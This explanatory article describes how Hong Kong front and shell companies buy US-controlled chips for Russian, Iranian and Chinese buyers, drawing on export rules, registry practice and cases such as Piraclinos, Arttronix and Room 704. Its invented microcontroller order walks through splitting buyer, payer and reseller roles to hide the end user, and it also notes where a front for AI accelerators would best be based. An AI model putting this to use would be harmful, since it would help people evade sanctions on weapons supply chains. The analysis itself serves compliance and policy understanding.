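# Hong Kong as a base for front companies that buy controlled chips

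## What a Hong Kong front company does in the chip trade

A front company buys goods in its own name for a buyer who wants to stay hidden. Front companies registered in Hong Kong order chips from manufacturers and distributors, then pass them to customers in mainland China, Russia or Iran whom the seller could not legally supply without a United States licence. Some of these companies have warehouses, salespeople and a real business in electronic parts. Many are shell companies, which have no staff, premises or business of their own.

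A "front" is defined by its role in a particular sale, while a "shell" is a company with few assets or operations. An established distributor can act as a front for a single order, and many shells never trade chips. A shell is useful as a front because its owners lose little by abandoning it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Hong Kong's Technology Lifeline to Russia* (2023), an article highly critical of the city's government, quotes a manager at a large American chip distributor on the "formless shell companies" and small traders that absorb secondary sales in Hong Kong. The manager said that if one is caught in an illegal trade, its owners can change its name or carry on through another company.

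### What makes a chip controlled

The American Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods need a licence for which destination, user and use. They cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS says many goods covered by the EAR need no licence to move between foreign countries. The rest need either a licence or a licence exception, a standing permission to ship under stated conditions.

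A controlled chip is one that may not lawfully go to a given country, user or use without a United States licence, so the same chip can be controlled for one customer and not for another. A seller can usually send a common microcontroller worth a few dollars to a washing-machine factory in Guangdong without a licence. The seller would have to apply for a licence to send it to a drone factory in Russia, and BIS would very probably refuse.

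These rules still apply after the goods leave the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines this to include sending or carrying the goods "in any manner". A handover between two companies in the same foreign country is called an in-country transfer, and the EAR cover that too. So a Taiwanese distributor has to consider American law when it sells an American chip to a Hong Kong trader, and so does the trader when it sells the chip to another Hong Kong firm. Foreign-made goods can also fall under the EAR, for instance if they contain more than a set share of American parts.

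In Hong Kong's own statistics, "re-export" has a slightly different meaning. It covers imported goods that leave the city without further manufacture, including those going to the mainland.

Transshipment means passing goods through a port on the way to somewhere else, sometimes to hide the destination. Most of it is the routine transfer of cargo from one aircraft to another. Under the EAR, a re-export that passes through one country on its way to another counts as a re-export to the final destination, according to the freight company V. Alexander's *What is a Reexport?* (2022). But the final destination can be hard to identify. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, investigators can seldom detect a diversion from trade data, because they have to see several stages of the supply chain at once.

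A seller that follows the rules carefully checks a new customer's country and name before shipping. Almost any Russian chip buyer fails the country check. A mainland Chinese laboratory may fail the name check, because BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which shipments need a licence. Each buyer therefore needs an unlisted company to place the order from somewhere that raises no immediate objection.

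### Two trades, two kinds of chip

The first trade supplies weapons makers in Russia and Iran with cheap, common parts such as microcontrollers, signal processors and power-management chips. Gerut reported in the Fortune article *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) that such parts make up most of the nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year. She also cites a count by Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention, which found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72% of them to the United States. Cars, medical devices and kitchen appliances use the same kinds of parts, and distributors worldwide stock them. Congress acknowledged in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that controls which one country imposes alone on widely available goods "generally are less effective".

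The second trade supplies buyers in mainland China with AI accelerators, the high-end chips that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. Since October 2022 BIS has restricted chips above certain performance thresholds, while sellers still routinely supply China with older and slower ones. The thresholds and the licensing policy have since changed. According to Fong's opinion column in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *HK emerges as strategic hub for AI chip reexports*, Washington moved early in 2026 from blanket restrictions to case-by-case approval combined with tariffs. Each item also costs far more than in the first trade. In one American case that Gerut describes, prosecutors allege an attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each.

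An ordinary chip can usually enter Hong Kong without an American licence, and the Hong Kong company breaks the law when it ships the chip on to Russia or Iran. An AI accelerator above the export-control thresholds needs a licence for Hong Kong, as it does for Shenzhen, because the United States stopped treating the city separately from the mainland in 2020. Smugglers therefore have reason to name a buyer in a third country, such as Thailand or Malaysia, and to use the Hong Kong company for payment, brokerage or a later leg of the journey.

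### The roles in a sale

One company can fill every role in a purchase, or several companies can divide the roles among themselves.

| Role | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Named buyer | Places the order and tells the seller what the chips are for |
| Consignee | Gives the delivery address and receives the goods |
| Payer | Sends the money from its own bank account |
| Freight handler | Stores, repacks and forwards the cartons |
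| Reseller | Takes ownership and sells the goods on under a new invoice |

The EAR have specific terms for the parties to a transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the purchaser as the person abroad who has entered into the transaction to buy the item for delivery to the "ultimate consignee". The Code of Federal Regulations' *General instructions for license applications* (2011) covers the other parties. An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a bank or freight forwarder, who takes possession of the goods to pass them along. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the goods, and the end-user is the person abroad who finally uses them. A forwarding agent cannot be the ultimate consignee or the end-user. A front company gets around these requirements by naming itself or a harmless customer in place of the real recipient.

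Front companies can hide their customers more easily because honest resellers often keep theirs secret too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), a guide for American exporters, discusses a foreign distributor that refuses to name its customers for fear of losing them to the supplier. The exporter shows due diligence by asking for the end user's name and address, but may not get an answer. A Hong Kong trader's refusal to name its customers is therefore weak evidence that it is a front company.

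The order in this example is invented, including the companies and prices. A plant outside Moscow builds guidance units for drones and wants 20,000 American-brand microcontrollers at $5 each. A distributor in Taiwan has them in stock but cannot send them to Russia without a licence, so the plant's purchasing agent goes to Trader A, a Hong Kong company with one director and a rented address.

Trader A, the named buyer, sends the distributor a purchase order and a signed statement that the chips will go into air conditioners made in Dongguan. Trader B, the payer, has the same director and sends the $100,000 from a bank account that the agent has funded in advance. The distributor flies the cartons to a warehouse in Kwai Chung, beside Hong Kong's container port. Trader A is the consignee on the air waybill, and a freight company signs for the delivery on its behalf. Over the next few days, the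 freight company removes the distributor's labels, repacks the chips and books them onto a flight out. A new invoice shows Trader C, the reseller, selling "electronic parts" at $9 each to an importer in Moscow, which delivers the chips to the plant.

The distributor's file now shows a Hong Kong customer, a Hong Kong delivery address, a payment from a Hong Kong bank and a believable use for the goods. The Russian customs entry names Trader C, a company the distributor has never heard of. To connect the two records, an investigator would need the warehouse's papers or the bank's. Trader A could have done all of this by itself, but then the same name would appear in both records, and a single BIS listing would close the whole route. Because the chips were bound for Russia from the start, the flight from Taiwan is legally part of a re-export to Russia under the transit rule, even though it looks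 like a routine sale of a common part to Hong Kong.

If the order were for servers full of AI accelerators for a data centre in Shenzhen, instead of microcontrollers for the plant, Trader A would be a poor choice of buyer because its Hong Kong address would immediately raise the question of a licence. A company in Malaysia would be a better choice to sign the purchase order, though Trader B's bank account would still be just as useful to the agent.

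### The lawful trade around it

Front companies in Hong Kong can hide among a great deal of ordinary trade. The city is a free port with no import tariffs or capital controls, and it borders Shenzhen, one of the mainland's main centres of electronics manufacturing. It is also a separate customs territory with its own customs service, so goods crossing to or from the mainland need a declaration. CME Group (2023) notes that Hong Kong's trade statistics are based on these import and export declarations. The accuracy of the statistics therefore depends on traders declaring goods truthfully, and the figures leave out cargo that only changes planes in Hong Kong under a single through bill of lading.

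Hong Kong was the world's fifth-largest trader of goods in 2025, with imports and exports totalling $1,585 billion, according to World Trade Organization figures in the Hong Kong government's notice *HK rises to 5th largest trading entity* (2026). Exports in October 2026 rose 65.6% on a year earlier to HK$764.5 billion (about $97.5 billion), Xinhua reported from the official release in *Hong Kong exports surge 65.6 pct year on year in October* (2026). The government attributes the growth to AI-related electronics.

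Chips are the largest single item in Hong Kong's trade. The latest full-year figures in Comtrade, the United Nations database of official trade returns, are for 2025. Integrated circuits made up 32.6% of that year's $835.0 billion of imports and 34.8% of its $754.5 billion of exports, according to the summary in Bank of Scotland's *Foreign Trade in Figures*. That is about $272 billion of chips imported and $263 billion exported. Hong Kong has no large chip factories, so nearly all the exported chips count as re-exports in trade statistics. About 84% of chip exports by value, or $219.35 billion, went to the mainland, according to the Comtrade figure in Trading Economics' *Hong Kong Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to China*.

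By Bloomberg's calculation, reported in The Next Web's *Hong Kong now handles more than half of China's chip imports* (2026), Hong Kong re-exported $124 billion of chips to the mainland between January and May 2026. That equals 52% of China's chip imports, up from about a third a decade earlier. About 40% of the chips Hong Kong handles come from the mainland and a fifth from Taiwan, according to the same article. If those proportions also held in 2025, chips from outside the mainland would have come to roughly $163 billion, well short of the $219 billion that Hong Kong sent to the mainland, so many chips must leave the mainland and return.

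This traffic has ordinary commercial reasons. Chips are light, valuable and needed quickly, so they suit an airport with frequent flights, and manufacturers can store them in Hong Kong warehouses until a buyer wants them. Rules for flying electronics out of the mainland are stricter. Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar and former Hong Kong legislator whom The Next Web quotes from Bloomberg, adds that the city's middlemen know how to handle payments, and mainland firms may find that simpler than paying foreign suppliers directly. Hong Kong companies therefore routinely buy chips and send them to somebody else, so the invented Trader A would not stand out.

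A rough estimate of the unlawful share of the trade is possible for Russia. The Free Russia Foundation, a campaign group opposed to the Kremlin, put Hong Kong's chip exports to Russia at around $400 million in 2022, a figure that the Carnegie Endowment article repeats. The article also puts the city's imports of integrated circuits at $162 billion in 2020. The exports to Russia equal about a quarter of one per cent of those imports, although the years do not match and some of the exports may have been lawful. This is a tiny share of Hong Kong's business, but $400 million is enough to buy a large number of microcontrollers.

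Customs totals cannot provide a comparable estimate for AI accelerators because they do not record chip models. Bloomberg believes the American chips reaching the city are probably ones that fall outside the restrictions. Headlines about "AI-related" trade can mislead because the category is broad. *AI-Driven Surge Bolsters Hong Kong's Electronics Trade*, from the city's trade promotion body, HKTDC, puts such goods at 57% of Hong Kong's exports in the first five months of 2026, but counts memory devices, computer parts, processors and telecommunications equipment among them. Memory chips alone were 15.7% of all exports. HKTDC also attributes a significant part of the recent growth to higher prices, so the value of chips passing through Hong Kong can jump without a matching rise in their number or in smuggling.

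## How a Hong Kong company is formed, owned and dissolved

Trader A, the invented buyer in the microcontroller order, would almost certainly be a private company limited by shares. Shareholders in such a company can lose only what they have agreed to pay for their shares, and Hong Kong law sets no minimum for that amount. If the company fails, a founder with a single HK$1 share loses only that dollar and the setup cost.

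### Setting one up

The Companies Registry is the government office that registers companies and keeps the public record of them. According to its *Incorporation of a local limited company in Hong Kong*, a founder submits an incorporation form (NNC1), the company's articles of association (its internal rules) and a notice for the business registration office (IRBR1). The Registry rejects a name that another company already has, and anyone can check names beforehand for free. An online applicant normally gets the certificates of incorporation and business registration within an hour. A paper application takes about four working days.

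The form must name the first directors, a company secretary and a registered office in Hong Kong. At least one director must be a person rather than a company. Directors can live anywhere, and the Companies Registry confirms that non-residents may found companies. The secretary, who keeps the company's records and files its returns, must be either a person who ordinarily lives in Hong Kong or a firm with an address there. A sole director cannot also be the secretary. A founder in Moscow or Shenzhen therefore needs a local secretary, and specialist firms sell that service along with an address. The articles do not have to state what business the company is in.

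Incorporation costs HK$1,545 online and HK$1,720 on paper. One year of business registration costs another HK$2,350, according to the Inland Revenue Department's *Business Registration Fee and Levy Table* for April 2026 to March 2027. These fees do not cover the company secretary or the registered address. Statrys (2026), which sells company formation services, surveyed 512 entrepreneurs and found an average total cost of HK$9,474, including mandatory services.

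| Cost of opening | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Online incorporation | HK$1,545 | HK$15,450 |
| Business registration, one year | HK$2,350 | HK$23,500 |
| Government fees together | HK$3,895 (about $500) | HK$38,950 (about $5,000) |
| Average total in the Statrys survey | HK$9,474 (about $1,200) | HK$94,740 (about $12,100) |

The $80,000 margin on the invented microcontroller order would pay the government fees for ten companies sixteen times over.

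Registering ten companies takes hardly longer than registering one, since an applicant who files ten forms online in the morning can normally expect all ten sets of certificates the same day. The preparation is slower because, as Statrys points out, the founder has to find a company secretary before filing. Registration does not include a bank account, and a bank makes its own checks before opening one.

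### Keeping it going

A private company that files its annual return within 42 days of its anniversary pays HK$105, according to the Companies Registry's *Price Guide to Main Services* (2025). The fee rises the later the company files, reaching HK$3,480 after nine months. Air Corporate, a formation agent, estimates the total yearly cost at $1,500 to $3,000, including the secretary, address, business registration, audit and tax return.

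Taxes are also low. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), a report by a Ukrainian think tank that wants faster sanctions on Russia's suppliers, gives the rates as 8.25% on the first HK$2 million of profit and 16.5% above that. Hong Kong has no value-added tax and does not tax dividends or profits from business outside the city. If the $80,000 margin on the microcontrollers were all taxable profit, the company would owe $6,600. It would owe nothing if it could convince the tax authority that the profit arose abroad, for instance because its director negotiated every purchase and sale from Moscow.

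The audit requirement makes front companies more expensive to maintain. Most Hong Kong companies must have a local practising accountant audit their yearly accounts, and must support their profits tax return with those accounts, according to Business Bank Index (2026), a guide to business banking. Each front company needs its own audit, so keeping ten in good order would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year at Air Corporate's rates. But the first profits tax return usually arrives about 18 months after incorporation, according to Sleek, another formation agent, so an owner who needs a company for only a year may hope to be gone before an auditor examines the accounts.

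### What a searcher can see

Anyone can look up a Hong Kong company. The Registry sells a summary of a company's particulars for HK$22, and online access to its annual return, which names the directors, shareholders and secretary, for HK$16 to HK$23. A list of the companies a given person directs costs another HK$22. A searcher can therefore learn who legally holds a company's shares and offices for under US$10.

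The person who controls the company may not be its listed director or shareholder. A nominee director signs on another person's instructions, and a nominee shareholder holds shares on another person's behalf. Both arrangements are lawful, and someone searching the company's records usually cannot tell a nominee from a real owner.

Since March 2018, Hong Kong companies have had to keep a significant controllers register, a record of the people who really own or control them. The Companies Registry defines a controller as anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, directly or indirectly, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise exercises significant influence or control. Shares held by a nominee count as belonging to the person behind the nominee. If a Moscow purchasing agent owned Trader A through a nominee in Cyprus, the company would have to name the agent in the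 register.

Few people can read this register, however. The company keeps it at its own office or elsewhere in Hong Kong and does not send the Registry a copy. Nine public bodies, among them the Registry, the police, customs and the tax authority, may inspect it, but only for work against money laundering or terrorist financing, according to *Ultimate Beneficial Owners in Hong Kong* on the law blog Legalmondo. Neither a chip distributor in Taiwan nor BIS has a right to see it. If the company fails to keep the register, it and every responsible person face a fine of HK$25,000 (about $3,200), plus HK$700 for each day the failure continues, according to the Companies Registry (2023). The Registry also makes site visits. But the company fills in the register itself, so an owner who is prepared to lie to a distributor about air conditioners can also enter a nominee as the controller.

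The public record has become less detailed. In October 2022 the Companies Registry replaced directors' home addresses and full identity numbers in its directors index with correspondence addresses and partial identity numbers. It also stopped showing the full details in newly filed documents. The last stage began in December 2023, according to the Registry's *Commencement of Phase 3 of New Inspection Regime* (2023), and people can now ask the Registry to withhold the same details from older filings. Certain "specified persons" may apply for the full information. The official reason for the change is privacy. The Registry notes that by January 2013 the register held personal data on more than a million current and former directors. The change makes it harder for outside investigators to tell apart two directors with the same common name, or to connect one person's companies.

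An entry in the register does not prove that the filing was true. In January 2026 Cheng and Chen, in *Hong Kong firm sanctioned by US in Venezuela crackdown*, reported that a company the US had sanctioned over Venezuelan oil had registered a fictitious address.

### Piraclinos: one company, changing names

Between its 2023 annual return and May 2024, Piraclinos Limited had two owners and three directors. The owners and the first director had addresses in Cyprus, and the later directors came from Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. In *Beneath the Harbor*, the American sanctions lawyer Bickett (2024) traced these changes through the company's filings. He wrote the report for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a Washington group that campaigns against Beijing's crackdown in the city.

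The first of these directors sat on the boards of 176 Hong Kong companies, most of which had no apparent link to trade with Russia. She seems to have been a tax consultant at a Cyprus corporate services firm, and Bickett thinks she may have known little about the companies she nominally ran. The earlier owner had worked for a company registration business with Russian origins. An investigator who bought every filing would find five names but could not tell from them who ran Piraclinos.

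On its website, Piraclinos called itself a wholesaler of charcoal and fertilisers. Bickett checked this against Russian customs records collected by C4ADS, a Washington security nonprofit. In December 2023 Piraclinos shipped more than $2.5 million of goods on the Common High Priority List, the 50 customs codes for goods that Russia most needs for weapons. All of it went to VMK, a Russian electronics supplier that the United States had sanctioned three months earlier. Piraclinos was the only Hong Kong company that sent VMK such goods that month. Across 2022 and 2023, most of its cargoes to Russia were integrated circuits, and none were fertiliser or charcoal. Bickett concedes that it may have sold those elsewhere.

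The $2.5 million figure is uncertain because $2.03 million of it comes from a single shipment of "amplifiers". The customs entry lists the maker as Compound Photonics, an American company that produced tiny display screens and no amplifiers, so either the maker or the contents must be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. The exclusive dealing with VMK and the two years of integrated circuit shipments do not depend on that entry, so they are better evidence for Bickett's conclusion that Piraclinos was probably a front company, possibly for VMK itself.

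The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar view. Its *Revisions to the Entity List* (August 2024) included Piraclinos in a group of 34 companies that had supplied American components on behalf of sanctioned Russian entities or others linked to Russia's defence industry, but set out no evidence about Piraclinos in particular. The listing applies to the company whoever owns it, so changing its shareholders again would not have lifted the licence requirement, and forming a new company would have been more useful.

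### Closing a company

The owner of a solvent private company can dissolve it by applying to the Companies Registry for deregistration, which the Registry calls "relatively simple, inexpensive and quick". All the shareholders must agree. The company must have done no business for three months and have no debts, no part in any legal proceedings and no land or buildings in Hong Kong.

To close a company, the owner first obtains a notice from the Inland Revenue Department that it has no objection, which costs HK$270, according to Sleek's *How to Deregister a Company in Hong Kong*. Within three months of the notice, the owner applies to the Companies Registry and pays another HK$420, bringing the total fees to HK$690, or about $90. The Registry's *How to deregister a defunct solvent company?* advises owners to dispose of the company's property beforehand, including any money in the bank. The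 Registry then publishes a notice in the Government Gazette. A three-month wait follows, according to Statrys' *How to Strike-Off and Deregister a Company in Hong Kong*.

Someone who knowingly gives false information in the application risks a fine of HK$300,000 and two years in prison. A creditor can also ask a court to restore a dissolved company. If an owner abandons the company, late fees and the risk of prosecution build up until the Registrar strikes it off as inactive.

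These safeguards mainly protect creditors and the tax authority, and none of the conditions concerns foreign sanctions. The Registry keeps a register of disqualification orders against directors, but being put on a US list does not count as a disqualification order. The owner of a company on a US list can therefore close it and open another in the ordinary way.

### Arttronix and ETS International

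Arttronix International (HK) Limited was more than ten years old when the United States acted against it, and it advertised a long catalogue of parts, from capacitors and cables to integrated circuits. It supplied electronic components to Pardazan System Namad Arman (PASNA), an Iranian company that buys for the country's defence industry, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Procurement Network Supporting Iran's UAV and Military Programs* (2023). The Treasury classed Arttronix as one of PASNA's suppliers and used the term "front companies" for two others, in Iran and Malaysia. It also reported that Arttronix did business under another name, Aderal Industrial.

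Bickett reconstructed what happened next from the company's filings. The founding date below comes from *Sanctions List Search*, the online tool of OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the SDN list. The Treasury freezes the assets of parties on that list and bars Americans from dealing with them. The date of the Entity List addition comes from Iran Watch's *Arttronix International (HK) Ltd* (2023).

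| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November 2012 | Founders set up Arttronix |
| 2 March 2023 | BIS adds it to the Entity List |
| 19 April 2023 | The Treasury adds it to the SDN list |
| 21 April 2023 | Its company secretary resigns |
| 26 April 2023 | Its owners resolve to stop trading |
| 28 April 2023 | They ask the tax authority for a notice of no objection |
| 15 January 2024 | The tax authority issues the notice |
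| 1 February 2024 | Li Jianwang, a director and co-owner, applies to deregister Arttronix |
| 24 April 2024 | Li applies to incorporate ETS International (HK) Limited |
| 1 May 2024 | The Registry registers ETS |

The owners acted within days of the Treasury's action, but the tax authority took more than eight months to issue its notice. Li's new company took a week to set up. Li did not have to wait for the old company to be dissolved, and the two probably overlapped, although Bickett's summary has Li starting again after the dissolution was complete. The Registry usually publishes its Gazette notice about three weeks after it acknowledges an application, so with the three-month wait, Arttronix is very unlikely to have been dissolved before late May.

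A routine search would not have connected the two companies, because Li registered with a mainland Chinese identity number, and Bickett explains that the Registry does not enter those in its searchable database. Bickett found the link by buying individual filings for both companies and comparing the identity numbers. Li is the director of ETS, but its sole shareholder on paper is another person, who gave as their home address the Shenzhen flat that Li had listed in Arttronix's filings.

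That arrangement matters under American law because the Treasury treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it. The Treasury had listed Arttronix but not Li, so the rule would not have covered even a company that Li owned openly, and ETS's shares are held in someone else's name. Neither Li nor ETS was under US sanctions when Bickett wrote in July 2024. Two years later, OFAC still listed Arttronix, with Aderal as its only alias and no mention of ETS.

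Bickett takes the case as proof that sanctions evaders can easily resume business. His evidence shows that Li could register a new company without difficulty, but it includes no sales by ETS to Iran or anyone else, so it is unknown whether the old trade resumed.

Other owners do not seem to have set up new companies. Hongkong Himark Electron Model, which the Treasury sanctioned in September 2023 for selling drone motors to Iran, lost its company secretary six weeks later and had not replaced it by the following summer. Bickett found no new directorship for the company's sole director, though Bickett could have missed a company in a nominee's name. The owner of Speed Business Trading, another of Bickett's cases, had dissolved the company almost two years before BIS put it on the Entity List.

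American agencies can sanction a company within months of its founding. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lists HK Hesin Industry as founded on 19 December 2025, and the company was on the SDN list under an Iran programme by July 2026.

### Suspect companies among 1.6 million

Hong Kong had a record 1,609,720 local companies on its register at the end of June 2026, according to the Companies Registry (2026). Founders registered 122,481 companies in the first half of 2026, or about 680 a day, which was 45% more than the 84,293 that the Companies Registry (2025) counted for the first half of 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that 195,343 companies joined the register in all of 2025 and 99,406 were dissolved.

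Known suspects make up a very small share of these totals. Bickett counted 206 Hong Kong companies that sent Western-branded or allied goods in 11 high-priority categories to Russia in December 2023, equal to about one in 7,800 of the companies now on the register. StateWatch, using different trade data, identified 55 Hong Kong exporters of sanctioned critical goods to Russia between the start of 2024 and February 2025, or about one in 29,000. Both counts leave out companies that trade with Iran or broker AI accelerators, and Bickett's covers only one month. But even if the true number of front companies were ten times Bickett's figure, they would make up little more than one in a thousand registered companies. The share among chip traders must be much higher, because many registered companies trade no goods.

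Recent formation is a poor warning sign by itself because so many companies are new. It would also miss most of StateWatch's 55 exporters, since only about 38% were formed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Seventeen of the 55 were already under sanctions, but most of those founded in 2023 and 2024 were not. StateWatch reads this as a sign that new companies are being formed faster than they are added to sanctions lists, though part of the gap may reflect the time it takes to build a case.

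The Hong Kong government defends its company law as a service to business. In *Local firms hit record 1.49m* (2025), its news service presented recent amendments as part of a policy of attracting enterprises and investment. One of them lets foreign companies move their legal home to the city. The features that suit Trader A also suit a German toolmaker that wants a sales office near its Chinese customers, or two partners who want to try a business without risking their homes. Such owners need a company quickly, may live abroad, and want to close it cheaply if the business fails. StateWatch, though critical, also notes that Western companies are keen to set up in Hong Kong to reach Asian markets.

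This is a good defence of fast and cheap incorporation. Even Bickett's main recommendations are for the United States and its allies to sanction the individuals and service firms behind the companies, not for registration to be slowed. It is a weaker defence of keeping the controllers register closed, since letting suppliers look up who controls a toolmaker would cause the toolmaker to lose some privacy but would not delay it. Opening the register would expose only the owners who had filled it in truthfully, though a false entry would still give investigators a statement to check.

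## Company secretarial firms and shared addresses

Every Hong Kong company must have a company secretary, and a founder who lives abroad usually hires a firm for the job. The firm often rents the founder an address too. Hundreds of unrelated companies can therefore share one secretary and one registered office, which makes it hard to tell whether two suspicious companies at the same address are connected.

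### Why the law requires a secretary

A company's directors may all live abroad, but its secretary must be based in Hong Kong and so may be the only officer within reach of the authorities. The Hong Kong Government's *Companies Ordinance* sets this requirement for secretaries, and the 1984 version has it in almost the same words, with a note comparing the section to one in Britain's Companies Act of 1948.

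A company's sole director cannot also be its secretary, and cannot fill the post with another company that he alone directs. Trader A, which has one director, therefore needs a second person or a firm as secretary. An individual needs no qualifications for the post. According to Sleek, an individual secretary of a private company needs no licence either, but a firm that acts as secretary by way of business does. A founder can therefore appoint a relative in Hong Kong, unpaid.

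A company must notify the Companies Registry within 15 days when a director or secretary joins or leaves. A secretary can normally resign at any time, and must notify the Registry directly if it has reason to think the company will not. These notices help investigators. For example, Bickett could tell from the public file that Arttronix's secretary resigned two days after the US Treasury sanctioned the company.

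If a company has no secretary, the Registrar can order it to appoint one within one to three months. If the company ignores the order, it and every person responsible commit an offence, and each faces a fine plus HK$2,000 for every day the offence continues. But the Registrar does not have to issue the order. Hongkong Himark, the seller of drone motors, had gone without a secretary for more than half a year when Bickett checked its file.

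### What the firms sell

According to Sleek, overseas founders and companies with a sole director typically choose a corporate secretary. The registered office cannot be a post-office box, so a founder without premises also has to rent an address, and whoever supplies it receives the company's official post. Offshore Company Corp's *Hong Kong Company Formation Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, a sales page, offers the secretary and the address together, along with a nominee director and a nominee shareholder for clients who want privacy. A client who buys all four can keep their name out of the public record.

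The secretary and the address are cheap. Founders in the Statrys survey spent an average of HK$9,474 to open a company. Government fees account for HK$3,895 of that, leaving about HK$5,600 ($715) for the secretary, the address and everything else.

Some firms do more than forward post. StateWatch's *Hong Kong Express for Russian Weapons* (2025) quotes the director of Sino Secretary, who told a Russian business magazine that his company helps clients with trademarks, bookkeeping and government inspections. These services are lawful, but bookkeeping lets a firm learn more about a client than forwarding post would, because the bookkeeper sees the client's invoices.

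### Licences and inspections

Before March 2018, these firms did not have to show that they were fit to do the work, according to *Enhancing Hong Kong's professionalism* by Vistra, itself a provider. They now need a licence from the Companies Registry, which assesses the firm and the people who own and run it, and can refuse an applicant or later suspend a licensee. The Registry's *Guideline on Licensing of Trust or Company Service Providers* (2018) says that operating without a licence is an offence. Vistra puts the maximum penalty at HK$100,000 (about $12,800) and six months in prison.

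The licence comes under Hong Kong's anti-money-laundering ordinance, which requires a company service provider to carry out "customer due diligence" and keep records of it. The provider must identify the client, find out who really owns or controls the client's company, and ask what the client wants the company for. If a Moscow purchasing agent owned Trader A through a nominee in Cyprus, the provider's file should contain the agent's name, even though the public record would not.

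The provider can accept "trade in electronic parts" as a statement of the company's purpose. It has no duty to check the goods, look them up in the American export rules or find out who receives them, so it could comply fully with the ordinance while serving a client that ships microcontrollers to a drone factory.

Some company secretaries answer to a professional body instead of the Registry for these checks. Slides from the Hong Kong Trustees' Association (2018) show that the Law Society supervises lawyers' checks and the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants supervises accountants' checks.

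Hong Kong had 7,412 licensed providers at the end of June 2026 (Hong Kong China News Agency, *香港本地公司逾160萬間創新高*, 2026), up from 7,220 six months earlier (Hong Kong government, *Local firms hit record total of 1.55m*, 2026). The table compares enforcement in the last two years for which the Companies Registry has published annual reports, using figures from Companies Registry (2024) and its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

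| Year to 31 March | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensees at year end | 7,007 | 6,899 |
| New licences | 486 | 824 |
| On-site inspections | 1,242 | 1,130 |
| Warning letters | 252 | 473 |
| Summonses | 128 | 120 |
| Licensees disciplined | 28 | 20 |

In the later year the Registry made about one inspection for every six licensees. At that rate it would inspect the average provider once every six years, or once in two licence terms. Warning letters nearly doubled, but the Registry disciplined only about one licensee in 345.

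The government's auditors have criticised this work. According to the Audit Commission's *Work of the Companies Registry* (2025), the Registry took an average of 854 days after an inspection to send a warning letter about minor deficiencies. The slowest took 1,389 days, longer than a full licence term. The average is based on only 31 letters sent in 2024–25, fewer than the 473 in the annual report, so the auditors apparently looked at a narrower category.

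The Registry kept an "alert list" of people and companies that were under investigation or convicted under the ordinance, or that the police and other agencies had referred. The list was a spreadsheet with a shared password and no record of who had changed what. In June 2022 the Registry promised to study moving it into its licensing system, but three years later it had made no progress.

Many providers let their licences lapse. A licensee who misses the renewal deadline, 60 days before expiry, has to apply for a new licence. The Registry received 3,357 applications for new licences in the five years to March 2025, and 895 of them came from firms that had missed the deadline by no more than about four months. More than a quarter of the "new" applicants were existing providers, so the count of new licences exaggerates the industry's growth. In 725 of those cases, the old licence expired before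 the new one began, sometimes by more than a year. The auditors saw a risk that firms had kept operating during the gap, but did not show that any had.

The Audit Commission may have missed other problems because the ordinance's confidentiality rules allowed it to review only the Registry's guidelines and summaries that Registry staff had prepared. The Registrar accepted the Commission's recommendations.

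### Room 704, 135 Bonham Strand

In *The Illicit Flow of Technology to Russia Goes Through This Hong Kong Address*, Krolik and Mozur (2024) used Russian customs records to trace controlled chips to one office near Hong Kong's financial district. Their New York Times investigation took more than a year. They obtained the records from a trade-data company that did not want to be named, and checked them against other providers' data and through interviews with companies that appeared in them.

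The records covered Russian imports from July 2021 to early January 2024 under one customs heading, 8542.3, which includes chips that the United States has restricted. Each entry listed the importer, exporter, brand, value and number of units. The reporters checked the traders against sanctions lists. To find out who owned them, they read hundreds of company filings from Hong Kong and Ontario, along with website registrations and the Panama Papers, a set of leaked offshore files.

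An analysis of nearly 800,000 shipments found that more than 6,000 companies sent Russia almost $4 billion of restricted chips after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an average of roughly $650,000 each. By the last quarter of 2023, Russia was importing almost as many critical chips as in the same quarter of 2021.

The $4 billion covers every route into Russia, including those through mainland China, Turkey, India, Serbia and Singapore. Some retellings attribute all of it to Room 704. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* continues "through one Hong Kong address", but the article itself names the other countries and attributes $15 million to three companies at the address.

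Krolik and Mozur's figures support a much smaller share. The Bonham Strand companies had sold more than $21 million of restricted chips to Staut, a Russian supplier of military electronics, by the time the US Treasury sanctioned Staut in July 2023. That is about 0.5 per cent of the $4 billion. Sales to other customers would raise the share, but the amounts in the article leave it far below a tenth.

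The companies at the address had existed for some time. Alexey Chichenev, a Russian businessman living in Hong Kong, took control of one of them, Saril Overseas, in 2008. By 2022 he and a partner, Mikhail Vinogradov, controlled at least 11 companies there, several of which had worked in property development and trade. Only two of them, Kvantek and Superchip, sold chips to Russia before the invasion.

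Saril was at least 14 years old when it joined them in July 2022 with a $95,000 shipment of field-programmable gate arrays from the American company AMD. Customers can configure these chips after manufacture, and they are used in both modems and missiles. Saril went on to sell nearly $9 million of restricted chips. The three companies together shipped about $15 million in the second half of 2022, up from a little over $4 million in the same period of 2021.

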